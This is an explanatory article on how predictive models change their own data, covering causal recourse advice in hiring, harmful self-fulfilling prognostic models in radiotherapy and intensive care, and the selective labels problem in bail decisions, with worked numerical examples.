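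The advice to make commits would have kept working if few people had followed it. If 52 people without a degree had followed it, just over half of the active applicants in that group would still have been skilled. One more would have brought the share below half, and the retrained model would have rejected all active applicants without a degree.

### Three ways to search for advice

Let x be an applicant's present features, a an action and c its cost. Let X′ be her features after the action and L′ her skill, which is 1 if she is qualified and 0 if not. The three main recourse methods solve these problems:

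- Nearest counterfactual: minimise c(x, x′) subject to the model accepting x′
- Causal recourse: minimise c(x, a) subject to P(model accepts X′ | x, do(a)) ≥ t
- Improvement-focused causal recourse: minimise c(x, a) subject to P(L′ = 1 | x, do(a)) ≥ t

The number t is the chance of success that the method aims for. Causal recourse, the method from the loan case, tries to obtain a favorable decision from the model. The improvement-focused method of König and colleagues tries to improve the outcome that the model is supposed to predict. As long as every action takes some effort, the improvement-focused method never recommends changing a feature that does not cause the outcome, because the change would not improve it.

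For an applicant with no degree and no GitHub activity, the nearest profile the model accepts differs only in having GitHub activity. Causal recourse also recommends making commits if that takes less effort than getting a degree. The improvement-focused method rules out commits because they leave her chance of being skilled at 3 per cent.

To work out what a degree would do for her, the method has to allow for both possibilities about her present skill, which the company does not know. The chance that she is already skilled is 10/370. If she isn't, the degree gives her a 75 per cent chance of becoming so. Together this gives

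10/370 × 1 + 360/370 × 0.75 = 0.76

This calculation requires the equations of the causal model. If only the graph is known, the method uses the average effect among similar people, which here is 80 per cent. That is slightly too high, because it leaves out what can be inferred about her from her inactivity on GitHub.

A qualified applicant also needs the model to recognise that she is qualified. König and colleagues prove that if the model's average score after the action equals the chance of improvement γ, and the model accepts scores above a threshold s, then

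chance of acceptance ≥ (γ − s)/(1 − s)

This holds because accepted people score at most 1 and rejected people at most s, so the average can reach γ only if enough people are accepted. With γ = 0.95 and s = 0.5, the chance of acceptance is at least 90 per cent. An accurate ordinary model meets the condition when advice relies on average effects, but the guarantee for advice tailored to one person requires a special model that also uses her old file and the action she took.

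König and colleagues argue that the company should want improvement too. If it guarantees to accept people who follow gaming advice, it commits itself to wrong decisions, but without a guarantee, applicants may put effort into something that stops working when the model changes. König and colleagues accept that gaming may be justified against a model that serves a morally questionable purpose.

They compared the methods on four simulated datasets, using 200 people in each of ten runs. One dataset resembles the hiring example, with education and programming experience as causes of skill and three measures of GitHub activity as effects. These are its results for versions that know the causal equations and aim for a 95 per cent chance of success (the nearest counterfactual has no such target):

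| Method | Became skilled | Accepted by the model | Accepted by a refitted model | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 76% | 1.34 |
| Causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 66% | 0.11 |
| Improvement-focused | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.23 |

The refitted models had similar accuracy and were trained on the same kind of data, with no records of people who had followed advice. Gaming advice could therefore fail after refitting even if nobody had yet acted on it. The improvement-focused advice required about 100 times as much effort as causal recourse, but that ratio depends on effort weights the researchers chose, which made one step up in education equal to 50,000 commits.

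In another dataset, every feature was a cause of the outcome, so nobody could game the model. Causal recourse still led to improvement in only 43 to 49 per cent of cases, because it selected the easiest way past a threshold of 50 per cent. The improvement-focused method achieved 75 to 95 per cent, depending on its target.

### Advice that survives its own effects

A prediction or explanation is *performative* if it changes the data later used to judge it. Here the change comes from applicants who follow advice, though it can also come from a decision that itself alters the outcome. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* calls a recourse method *performatively valid* if the best possible retrained model still accepts every profile that the old model accepted, whatever share of the new training data comes from people who followed the advice. The advice to make commits fails this test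 even though it works for up to 52 people.

The paper's main theorem gives a condition that guarantees validity. Let A stand for the action a person took, including no action for those the model had already accepted. The advice is valid if

A is independent of L′, given X′

In other words, once the company knows someone's new features, knowing whether she followed advice does not help it predict whether she is qualified. People the model had already accepted keep the same features, so those with a given profile are as likely to be qualified as before. If people who reach that profile by following advice are equally likely to be qualified, adding their records to the data does not change the score.

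In the invented example, 69 per cent of the original active applicants without a degree are skilled, compared with 3 per cent of those who used the tool to join that group. Knowing who used the tool therefore helps a great deal in predicting skill, and the advice fails. Among active graduates, 97 per cent of the original group are skilled, compared with 100 per cent of those who earned the degree on the tool's advice. This also violates the condition, but the difference favours the applicants, so the advice still works. The condition is therefore sufficient for valid advice, but not necessary.

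Without hidden confounders, the condition can fail only if the advice changes an effect of the outcome or if an effect of the outcome influenced who got which advice.

A psychiatric clinic illustrates advice that changes an effect. Each day, the clinic uses a patient's general safety score and a short examination of her mood to decide whether she may go out. Higher numbers mean safer. Her true safety that day is her general score plus random variation, and her examination score is her true safety plus more random variation. The general score and the two random variations are normally distributed with the same spread. Under the best model, she may go out if her two scores add up to at least zero.

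A patient with a general score of −1 therefore needs an examination score of 1, and the advice that takes the least effort to follow is to give whatever answers produce it. Among patients who got these scores honestly, 50 per cent are safe. Among those who only changed their answers, the examination score gives no information about safety, and 16 per cent are safe. If the new data include any of this second group, the predicted chance of being safe for this profile falls below 50 per cent. The least-effort advice brings people exactly to the threshold, so even a small drop means they are refused again.

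The other failure can occur even when the advice concerns only causes. In another of the paper's examples, half of all applicants have a degree, and an unobserved trait, autonomy, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Graduates are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and non-graduates if theirs is above 0.55. All graduates are active on GitHub, but non-graduates are active only if they are qualified. The model accepts active graduates, because 55 per cent of them are qualified, and rejects inactive non-graduates, because none of them are.

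The model's use of GitHub activity means that everyone it rejects has autonomy below 0.55. If they all earn degrees, only those above 0.45 become qualified, which is 0.10/0.55, or 18 per cent. They now look just like other graduates. If they make up a fifth of the active graduates in the new data, the share who are qualified is

0.2 × 0.18 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.476

The retrained model therefore rejects all active graduates, including those who never needed advice. The degree did help some people, but the company had selected those least likely to benefit, and their new profiles no longer show this.

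The paper proves that advice limited to causes avoids this problem in two kinds of setting. In the first, the unobserved factors are drawn afresh before the next decision, as the weather might be for a patient who applies for a day out. In the second, a person's new features reveal as much about those factors as her old ones did. For example, suppose skill equals education plus aptitude, and GitHub activity equals skill plus habit. Subtracting education from activity gives aptitude plus habit both before and after she earns a degree, so knowing that she followed the advice adds no information about those factors.

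### What happened in simulated retraining

The researchers tested the methods on five simulated datasets and one based on real college records, used to predict first-year grades. For the college data, they took a causal graph from earlier work and fitted linear equations to it. Each dataset had one cause and one effect of the outcome. A third of the records used to retrain the model described people who had followed advice. The table shows how much the acceptance rate of such people changed, in percentage points, when the retrained model replaced the original. "Noise" means the unobserved factors.

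| Dataset | Nearest counterfactual | Causal recourse, equations known | Causal recourse, graph only | Improvement-focused, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, noise added | −94 | −93 | −90 | 0 |
| Linear, noise multiplied | −85 | −85 | −85 | 0 |
| Curved, noise added | −88 | −87 | −87 | 0 |
| Curved, noise multiplied | −1 | −16 | −1 | 0 |
| Cubic | −98 | −98 | −98 | 0 |
| College grades | −81 | −81 | −79 | 0 |

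In the fourth dataset, following the nearest-counterfactual advice still lowered the chance of a good outcome for people with the same features by an average of 16 points, apparently too little to push many of them below the threshold. In the cubic dataset, the improvement-focused advice also changed this chance, raising it by an average of 21 points when the method was given the equations.

The theorem covers only the two linear simulations and the college data, which also used linear equations, so the improvement-focused method did better than the theory guarantees. But the researchers deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, which led both of the other methods to recommend changing the effect. The experiment therefore shows what happens when people follow such advice, but not how often real companies would give it. It also assumes that everyone follows the advice and that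 the method has the true equations or graph.

### Retraining again and again

A company may retrain its model many times, and each new model changes what applicants do next. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* studies this process using *performative prediction*, a framework that Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020 for models that change their own data. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data that results from its use gives the same model.

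Suppose a company predicts skill as w × commits, where both quantities are measured from their average and w starts at 1. In the original data the prediction is exactly right. Applicants respond by adding w fake commits each, measured in standard deviations. The best-fitting weight for the new data is

new w = 1/(1 + w²)

so w goes from 1 to 0.5, then to 0.8, then to 0.61, and eventually settles at about 0.68. That is the stable point. If fake commits are so cheap that applicants add 3w, the formula becomes 1/(1 + 9w²), and w ends up alternating between about 0.87 and 0.13. The company trusts commits, applicants flood it with them, it stops trusting them, applicants stop bothering, and the cycle begins again.

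If applicants instead raise a feature that increases their skill by the same amount, the original weight of 1 still fits the data perfectly, however strongly they respond.

The paper generalises this to many features. An action a changes the features by Δx and the true outcome by Δy, and both changes include indirect effects along every path in the causal graph. The recommended action maximises

w · (x + Δx) − c(a)/κ

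where w now contains a weight for each feature, and a larger κ makes every action cheaper. The researchers assume that costs grow with the square of the change. The best action then does not depend on x, so everyone gets the same advice, whether or not the model would have accepted them.

They prove that repeated retraining comes close to a stable point if there is enough data and

κ < γ/(βΛ)

Here γ measures how sharply the error rises as the weights move away from their best values, and β measures how much the slope of the error changes when the weights or the data change. Λ combines the costs with the strength of the causal links, so it is large when a low-cost action has large effects. It also grows with the effect on the true outcome. Real improvement therefore counts in the guarantee as another source of instability, although in the one-feature example it keeps the weight constant.

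A stable model need not be the best one. In the example with w fake commits, a weight of 0.59 would give a smaller average squared error than the stable weight of 0.68, once applicants have responded to the weight in use. Retraining does not find the weight of 0.59, because each refit treats the applicants' latest behaviour as fixed. The paper proves that the stable model and the best model are close when κΛ is small.

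The researchers tested retraining on two credit datasets. The first was simulated from the seven-feature loan market that Karimi and colleagues had used. Retraining on this dataset converged quickly when κ was small, but not when κ was 5, 10 or 15. The second contained records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, condensed into six features. Retraining on it converged within a few rounds for every value of κ. The theorem guarantees convergence on either dataset only for κ below about 0.00000001, so it barely helps a company predict when retraining will converge.

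On both datasets, after people responded, the stable model had a lower error than a model that ignored their response, and its advantage grew with κ.

According to the abstract, accounting for causal effects reduces incentives to game the model, but no experiment measured gaming directly. The researchers also did not observe repayments by anyone who had followed the advice. For the Taiwanese clients, they replaced the record of who had defaulted with probabilities from a fitted model, then calculated how advice would change those probabilities. The results show how retraining behaves under these assumptions, but they do not show that real borrowers would become more reliable.

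### Advising only on causes

*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* recommends that companies give only advice that can improve an applicant's qualifications. To do this, a company must know which features affect those qualifications. König and colleagues assumed correct causal knowledge in their experiments, but acknowledge that it is rarely available.

Suppose that motivated people are more likely both to earn a degree and to learn programming on their own, and that this accounts for half of the difference in skill between graduates and others. A degree would then raise the proportion of skilled people from 20 to 50 per cent, instead of to 80. Of the 370 applicants who earn one on the company's advice, the model would accept 120 instead of 240. The original model would have accepted the same 120, so retraining would not explain the shortfall. Even if advice is performatively valid,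 most of the people who follow it can still be rejected if the company overestimates the effect of a cause.

Even a correct graph of the features may not show which actions would improve someone's ability. An applicant can raise her commit count by using an automatic tool or by working on a real project for a year, but only the project is likely to make her a better programmer. The records show the same number either way, so advice should name the activity as well as the number to raise.

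The other difficulty is that a master's degree may take years and a lot of money. The inactive applicant without a degree has a 76 per cent chance of becoming skilled if she earns one, so a method that aims for 95 per cent would give her no recommendation. In the example with autonomy, the degree makes only 18 per cent of rejected applicants qualified, so even a 50 per cent target leaves them all without advice. The average costs reported by König and colleagues include only people for whom the method found a recommendation.

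A lower target gives more people something to try, but more of them will fail. A company could tell applicants the estimated chance of success and let them decide, as König and colleagues suggest doing with the chance of acceptance. For someone who cannot afford the degree, fake commits may still be the best option as long as few others use them.

The company could instead stop using GitHub activity, which would remove the reason to fake it. In the invented example, a model that uses only the degree correctly classifies 80 per cent of the original applicants, compared with 90 per cent for the model that uses both features. It would also reject all 100 skilled applicants who have no degree, and they could get an interview only by paying for a qualification they do not need.

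## Radiotherapy: when outcomes appear to confirm a harmful model

In the hiring example, applicants changed the company's data by following its advice. A hospital can change its own data even if no patient sees a prediction, because its treatment decisions affect who survives. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a model harms patients while its measured accuracy improves.

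A cancer centre gives all its end-stage patients palliative radiotherapy, which is meant to relieve symptoms rather than cure. Because the treatment has side effects, experts advise the centre to treat fewer people. It decides to treat only the patients likely to live longest, assuming that the side effects are worthwhile for them. Researchers use the centre's records to build a model that predicts from a tumour's growth rate whether the patient will live another six months. Fast-growing tumours are more aggressive, so the model predicts a lower chance of survival for patients who have them, and the centre stops treating these patients. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is now withholding the treatment from the people it would help while treating others who don't benefit.

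### A better AUC and fewer survivors

Suppose the centre has 100 patients with each kind of tumour. In these invented figures, radiotherapy affects survival only in the fast group:

| Tumour growth | Survive six months with radiotherapy | Survive six months without it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 70% | 70% |
| Fast | 50% | 20% |

When the centre treated everyone, 120 of the 200 patients survived. Once it follows the model, 90 survive, and all 30 additional deaths are in the fast group.

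The AUC, as in the pneumonia project, measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. This model makes only two different predictions, and in that case

AUC = ½ × (sensitivity + specificity)

Here, sensitivity is the share of survivors who had slow tumours, and specificity is the share of deaths that occurred in patients with fast tumours. When everyone received radiotherapy, the AUC was ½ × (70/120 + 50/80), or 0.60. After deployment, it was ½ × (70/90 + 80/110), or 0.75.

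A team that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model works better in practice than it did on the old records. The AUC rose, with no change to the model, because withholding radiotherapy widened the survival gap between the two groups from 20 to 50 percentage points, making it easier to tell survivors from non-survivors by tumour growth.

### When a model is self-fulfilling and when it is harmful

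Let f(x) be the predicted chance of an outcome Y = 1 for patients with feature x. The hospital treats patients for whom f(x) is above a threshold λ. van Amsterdam and colleagues write π₀ for the old treatment policy and π_f for the new one. They call the model, together with its threshold, *self-fulfilling* if

AUC(π_f) ≥ AUC(π₀)

If Y = 1 is a good outcome, the model is *harmful* to the group with feature x when

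P_f(Y = 1 | X = x) < P₀(Y = 1 | X = x)

where P₀ and P_f are the probabilities under the old and new policies. For a bad outcome, the inequality is reversed. The radiotherapy model meets both definitions.

This meaning of "self-fulfilling" is narrower than the usual one. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a prediction that in some way makes itself true. The radiotherapy model predicted that 50 per cent of patients with fast tumours would survive, but only 20 per cent did, so its predicted survival rate became less accurate even though it ranked patients better. The definition based on AUC also covers models that change nothing, because their AUC stays the same.

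For simplicity, the proofs assume that the feature, the treatment and the outcome each have only two values. They also assume that the hospital used to treat either everyone or no one and now treats exactly one of the two groups, that the mix of patients stays the same, and that each group includes patients with and without the outcome. The new policy therefore changes the treatment of only one group, and any change in the AUC comes from that group's outcomes.

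Under these assumptions, a model is always self-fulfilling if treatment never makes the predicted outcome less likely in either group, and never self-fulfilling if treatment makes it less likely in both. Whether the model is harmful depends on whether the hospital has withdrawn a treatment that helped a group or introduced one that harms it. Neither result depends on how accurate the model was on the old records, so high accuracy in a validation study does not guarantee that patients will benefit.

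A change in AUC can therefore be good or bad news, depending on what the model predicts and whom the hospital treated before:

| Outcome predicted | Treated before | Treated with the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, such as survival | Everyone | Those with the best prospects | Harm | Benefit |
| Good, such as survival | No one | Those with the best prospects | Benefit | Harm |
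| Bad, such as a heart attack | Everyone | Those at highest risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Bad, such as a heart attack | No one | Those at highest risk | Harm | Benefit |

The last row describes much of preventive medicine. Suppose 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have heart attacks without treatment. A model then leads doctors to give the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk. The drug prevents 20 heart attacks, but the model's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60 because the two groups' risks are now closer together. A hospital that withdrew any model whose AUC fell would withdraw this one despite its benefit.

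*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how a successful model can seem inaccurate because doctors act on its warnings. In the paper's example, a model warns that a patient with sepsis will develop low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, the blood pressure holds, and the warning looks like a false alarm. The paper recommends recording how often staff act on a model's warnings, because if they usually do, a drop in accuracy may be a sign that the model is helping.

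The same question arises for models already in use. In 2021 Wong and colleagues tested a sepsis model that many American hospitals had installed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say the study's results may need a second look, because poor accuracy after deployment can mean either that a model transfers badly to new hospitals or that it has helped patients. They recommend their table only for reviewing models that hospitals deployed without proper evaluation, not for approving new ones. Few hospitals will fit the table's assumptions exactly, since most already treat some patients and not others.

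To see whether harmful self-fulfilling models require extreme conditions, the researchers calculated outcomes from the equation

log-odds of Y = β₀ + βₓx + βₜt + βₓₜxt

where t is 1 for treated patients and βₓₜ allows the treatment to work differently in the two groups. The preprint that van Amsterdam and colleagues posted in 2023 lists the values they tried, which make 4,840 combinations. Treatment multiplied the odds of the outcome in the first group by between 0.4 and 2.5. The researchers left out combinations in which the two groups had the same risk to begin with.

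Harmful self-fulfilling models appeared even in combinations where the treatment helps on average, which regulators normally require for approval. In some of these cases, the AUC rose by more than 0.1. Such models also appeared when the treatment worked about equally well in both groups, so the problem is not limited to unusual cases like the radiotherapy one, where only one group benefits. The experiment used no patient data and cannot show how often hospitals deploy such models.

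### Why stable calibration means unchanged outcomes

A model is *calibrated* if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. For example, of the patients it gives a 70 per cent chance of survival, 70 per cent survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that researchers check calibration much less often than AUC. A calibration check would have revealed a problem in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicted 50 per cent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20 per cent of them survived.

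The researchers prove that a model calibrated on the old records stays calibrated after deployment only if it has not altered the outcome in any group. Let π₀(x) and π_f(x) be 1 if the old and new policies treat the group with feature x, and 0 if they do not. The change in that group's chance of the outcome is

[π_f(x) − π₀(x)] × [P(Y(1) = 1 | x) − P(Y(0) = 1 | x)]

where Y(1) and Y(0) are the potential outcomes with and without treatment. For the fast tumours this is (0 − 1) × (0.5 − 0.2) = −0.3. It is zero only if the group's treatment has stayed the same or makes no difference to the outcome.

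Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is not useful for treatment decisions. This conclusion is too strong if a treatment causes harm that the predicted outcome does not include. Suppose the centre had withheld radiotherapy from patients with slow tumours instead. Survival would have stayed at 70 and 50 per cent, and the model would have remained calibrated with an AUC of 0.60. But 100 patients would have avoided the side effects, which was the reason for changing the policy.

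### Retraining on the results of the policy

A common response to poor calibration is to refit the model to recent records. The refitted radiotherapy model predicts 70 per cent survival for slow tumours and 20 per cent for fast ones. It is perfectly calibrated and has an AUC of 0.75, and the centre still treats only the slow group.

Refitting also makes tumour growth look more important in the explanation. When a model has only one feature, the feature's Shapley value is the patient's prediction minus the average prediction. For a patient with a fast tumour, this was 50 − 60 = −10 percentage points in the original model and is 20 − 45 = −25 points in the new one. Both explanations are faithful to their models, but a doctor who reads the second as a fact about the disease will blame tumour growth for what is largely an effect of withholding radiotherapy. If everyone received radiotherapy,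 the gap between the groups would be 20 points instead of 50.

The centre cannot correct this mistake using the new records, even if they list every treatment. All patients with slow tumours received radiotherapy and none with fast tumours did, so positivity fails in both groups. The centre's only evidence about treating fast tumours is in its old records, where half of these patients survived. A team that trains only on recent data to keep its model up to date would discard that evidence.

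Balcarcel and colleagues describe the same cycle with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In their illustration, a model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 gives a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9 per cent chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10 per cent chance, so such patients go without it and die. When the hospital retrains the model in 2025, the predicted chance falls to zero. ECMO may have improved since, but the hospital will not find out whether it now works for these patients, because none of them receive it.

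*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes an even more direct version, in which doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because a model predicts a high risk of death. When the patient dies, the prediction counts as correct, although nobody knows whether she would have survived if treatment had continued.

### Predicting the outcome under each treatment

One remedy is to change what the model predicts. *Prediction under intervention* means estimating a patient's risk under each treatment the doctor is considering:

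P(Y = 1 | X = x, do(T = 1)) and P(Y = 1 | X = x, do(T = 0))

For the radiotherapy patients, these predictions are the four percentages in the first table. The two predictions are the same for slow tumours and differ by 30 percentage points for fast ones, so a centre that had to ration radiotherapy would give priority to patients with fast tumours.

The centre could not have obtained these predictions from its own records, because it had always given everyone radiotherapy and so had no data on survival without it. It would have needed a trial, or records from hospitals that left some similar patients untreated.

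*The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) uses models from medical practice to show that the usual ways of handling treatment can give wrong answers, even when records include both treated and untreated patients. One of these ways is to add treatment as another input. The PREDICT model, based on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, gives a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication an 11 per cent risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. Changing the medication entry to "no" lowers the prediction to 8 per cent, but stopping the medication would probably not lower her risk. People with a history of high blood pressure are more likely both to take the drugs and to fall ill, and the model does not include that history.

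Restricting the data to one treatment group does not solve the problem. A review of 58 studies of models that predict outcomes with ECMO found that all of them used data only from patients who had received it. The stated main aim of eleven of the studies was to help doctors decide whether to start ECMO, but their models contain no information about how patients would do without it.

Developers can also ignore the effects of treatment, as with the asthma patients in the pneumonia project. QRISK3, which British family doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, predicts a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Its developers did not account for people who started taking statins during those ten years. A patient may therefore get a low score because similar people later took statins, and her risk without them may be higher.

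Prediction under intervention does not make the rest of the model's explanation causal. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, point out that the necessary assumptions usually hold for at most one variable, the treatment. They simulated 20,000 hospital patients and trained an ordinary model to predict kidney disease. It was well calibrated and had an AUC of 0.80. By its Shapley values, insulin prescription was the most important input, but in the simulation insulin had no effect on the kidneys. Diabetes, which the model did not include, caused both the prescriptions and the disease. Similarly, a sound radiotherapy model could show how much radiotherapy improves survival, but not how much slowing the tumour with a drug would.

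*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) extends the approach to more realistic decisions, in which doctors can choose among many treatments and reassess the patient repeatedly, but warns that users must check the assumptions carefully. One planned application is a tool for people with advanced lung cancer who are choosing a treatment. Its *Protocol for the development and validation of a risk score* acknowledges that standard accuracy checks do not work for predictions under intervention, because each patient's outcome is known only under the treatment they received. The developers plan to use versions of calibration and AUC designed for such predictions.

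### Emulating a trial from records

Researchers who cannot run a trial can try to estimate its result from records. In *target trial emulation*, they write down the trial they would run, including who could take part, the treatments compared, the start of follow-up and the outcome measured. They then apply the same rules to existing records. For radiotherapy, they might include every end-stage patient at several hospitals from the day their doctor decided for or against the treatment, and compare survival six months later, separately for slow and fast tumours.

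The starting date matters because a patient has to live long enough to receive treatment. Suppose that radiotherapy has no effect and starts a month after the decision. Of 100 patients whose doctors choose it, 20 die in the first month and 30 in the next five, and the same numbers die among 100 patients whose doctors decide against it. If the researchers compare those who had radiotherapy with everyone else, 50 of 80 treated patients survive the six months (63 per cent) but only 50 of 120 untreated ones (42 per cent). This error is called *immortal time bias*. Comparing patients according to the original decision gives the correct answer, 50 per cent survival in both groups.

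The researchers must also adjust for the lack of randomisation. One method, inverse probability weighting, weights each patient by one divided by her chance of getting the treatment she got. If doctors treat 80 per cent of fitter patients and 40 per cent of frailer ones, each treated fit patient counts as 1.25 people and each treated frail patient as 2.5. After weighting, the treated group has the same mix of fitness as all patients together. The researchers weight the untreated group in the same way.

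Weighting cannot remove hidden confounding, which can arise, for instance, if doctors judge a patient's fitness by watching her walk into the room and never write it down. Weighting also requires positivity, which failed at the cancer centre under both policies.

### What hospitals and regulators check

A hospital can also monitor patients' outcomes. In the example, survival among patients with fast tumours falls from 50 to 20 per cent, which would be hard to miss if the hospital reported that group separately. It should monitor treatment decisions too, since a change in who gets radiotherapy would suggest why survival fell. But other things may have changed at the same time, such as drugs, staff or referrals. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore prefer a trial that gives randomly chosen caregivers access to the model.

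*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a test of whether predictions affect outcomes, which a hospital could repeat as conditions change. The test only detects whether there is an effect, so a hospital that finds one still has to determine whether it is good or bad.

Official guidance has focused on predictive accuracy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that the American and European medicines regulators recommend monitoring models after deployment, but mainly or only for predictive performance. Balcarcel and colleagues add that TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for reporting studies of prediction models, does not require developers to describe how treatments prompted by a model might affect its later performance. According to Future Medicine's *Predictive Health Models*, a Birmingham research group warned that very few predictive models had been rigorously tested in real use.

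Neither the radiotherapy case nor the ECMO case describes a real hospital. Ian Simpson, a professor of biomedical informatics, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms* (April 2025) that Britain's National Health Service did not yet widely use AI models of this kind. But older scores can create the same danger. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score, intended to spare lung cancer patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. Treatment may be futile for these patients, but a poor outlook does not establish that. *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases*, a review from October 2026, similarly notes that most models in its field predict how patients will do under existing care, not which treatment would help them.

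In the same expert reaction, the surgeon Ewen Harrison imagined a hospital that predicts how well patients will recover after knee replacement. The hospital plans to give intensive rehabilitation to those who need it most, but runs short of money and reserves it for patients with the best predicted recovery. The others get less physiotherapy and recover poorly, as predicted.

*Development and validation of machine learning models for predicting rehabilitation non-response*, published in September 2026, presents real models for a similar purpose, trained and tested on clinical records from 2018 to 2024. The developers want clinics to use the predictions to intensify or change treatment for patients likely to respond poorly. They warn against using them to decide who gets rehabilitation, because giving fewer resources to patients with a poor prognosis could make the predictions come true. But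 a clinic short of physiotherapists could still use the scores to decide whom to treat.

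## Bail: learning when some outcomes are never seen

A court that decides on bail learns less from its decisions than a hospital, which sees how each patient fares under the treatment she received. If a judge releases a defendant before trial, the court finds out whether he returns for his hearing and whether the police arrest him again. If the judge keeps him in jail, he has no chance to skip the hearing or be rearrested, so the records contain no outcome for him. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) examines this difficulty. The "labels" are the outcomes a model learns from, and they are selective because earlier decisions determine which ones exist.

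Judges release defendants who seem safe, so released defendants are not typical of all defendants. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the core problem as having to evaluate a new system with data from the decision system that people want to improve.

### Weighting the outcomes that exist

Suppose a court handles 100 defendants of type A, who have no previous convictions, and 100 of type B, who have some. The judge releases 90 of type A, and nine of them (10 per cent) miss their hearing. She releases 30 of type B, and 12 of them (40 per cent) miss theirs. Of the 120 people released, 21 (17.5 per cent) fail to appear.

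That is too low an estimate of what would happen if the judge released everyone, because type B makes up half of all defendants but only a quarter of those released. Inverse probability weighting, the method from the radiotherapy case, corrects the imbalance by counting each released type A defendant as 1/0.9 = 1.11 people and each released type B defendant as 1/0.3 = 3.33. The estimated failure rate is

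(9/0.9 + 12/0.3) / 200 = (10 + 40) / 200 = 25 per cent

In general, the estimate is

(1/n) × Σ Rᵢ Yᵢ / e(xᵢ)

where n is the number of defendants, Rᵢ is 1 if the judge released defendant i, Yᵢ is 1 if he then failed to appear, and e(x) is the chance of release for people with recorded traits x.

The same method can evaluate a rule that no court has tried. If the rule releases people with traits x with probability π(x), each released defendant gets the weight π(x)/e(x) instead. A rule that releases all of type A and a random half of type B would lead to 9 × 1/0.9 = 10 failures among type A and 12 × 0.5/0.3 = 20 among type B, or 30 failures among 150 people released (20 per cent).

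Both calculations assume positivity and no hidden confounding. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even if the records include everything the judges knew. For example, if judges never release a certain type of defendant, there are no outcomes to weight. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using the judges' agreement to fill such gaps, by assuming that defendants whom judges consistently jail would have failed if released. This may be sensible if judges agree because the danger is obvious, but it also adds any prejudice they share to the data. The same approach can help researchers check whether a model trained on selective labels is likely to discriminate.

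### What the judge sees and the records omit

PBS Wisconsin described a bail hearing in Dane County for a man with three pending cases who had missed a court date. A prosecutor asked for $300 in bail, and a public defender asked for a second chance. The court commissioner, who decides bail there, called it a close call. What the lawyers said and how the man behaved could have tipped the decision, but a dataset of charges and convictions would include neither.

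Suppose half of the type B defendants in the invented court have a stable home. The judge learns which ones do, but nobody records it. She releases 25 of the 50 who have one, and nine of them (36 per cent) fail to appear. She releases only five of the 50 who don't, and three of them (60 per cent) fail to appear. The records show the same 30 releases and 12 failures as before, so the weighted estimate is still 25 per cent. But if she released everyone, 18 + 30 = 48 type B defendants would fail to appear instead of the 40 implied by the estimate, and the overall rate would be 29 per cent.

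If the court had recorded who had a home, weights of 1/0.5 = 2 and 1/0.1 = 10 would give the correct 48 failures. The estimate of 25 per cent is too low, an error that Kern and colleagues warn about: models trained on past decisions can systematically underestimate true risks.

### Comparing strict and lenient judges

Some courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges release more defendants than others. Lakkaraju and colleagues use these differences in a method they call *contraction*, which compares a model with judges without guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved.

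Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, of whom 18 fail, and a stricter colleague releases 70 of 100, of whom 12 fail. The cases were assigned at random, so the two groups of 100 should be similar. To test the model, a researcher starts with the 90 people the lenient judge released and "jails" the 20 with the highest predicted risk. The court knows how these 20 behaved because the lenient judge released them. If ten of them failed, the model would release 70 people with eight failures, four fewer than the stricter judge had with the same number of releases.

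The comparison works even if judges act on unrecorded information, because the model never releases anybody whose outcome is unknown. But it can test only rules that are at least as strict as the most lenient judge. The model also benefits from the ten jailings that the lenient judge chose, perhaps using information that was not available to the model.

Lakkaraju and colleagues applied contraction to data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues examined 758,027 bail cases in New York City from 2008 to 2013. Rambachan and Ludwig explain in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (2024) that judges there are supposed to predict whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. The 2018 study therefore mostly uses "crime" to mean failure to appear. In one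 of its simulations, following a model's ranking could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime.

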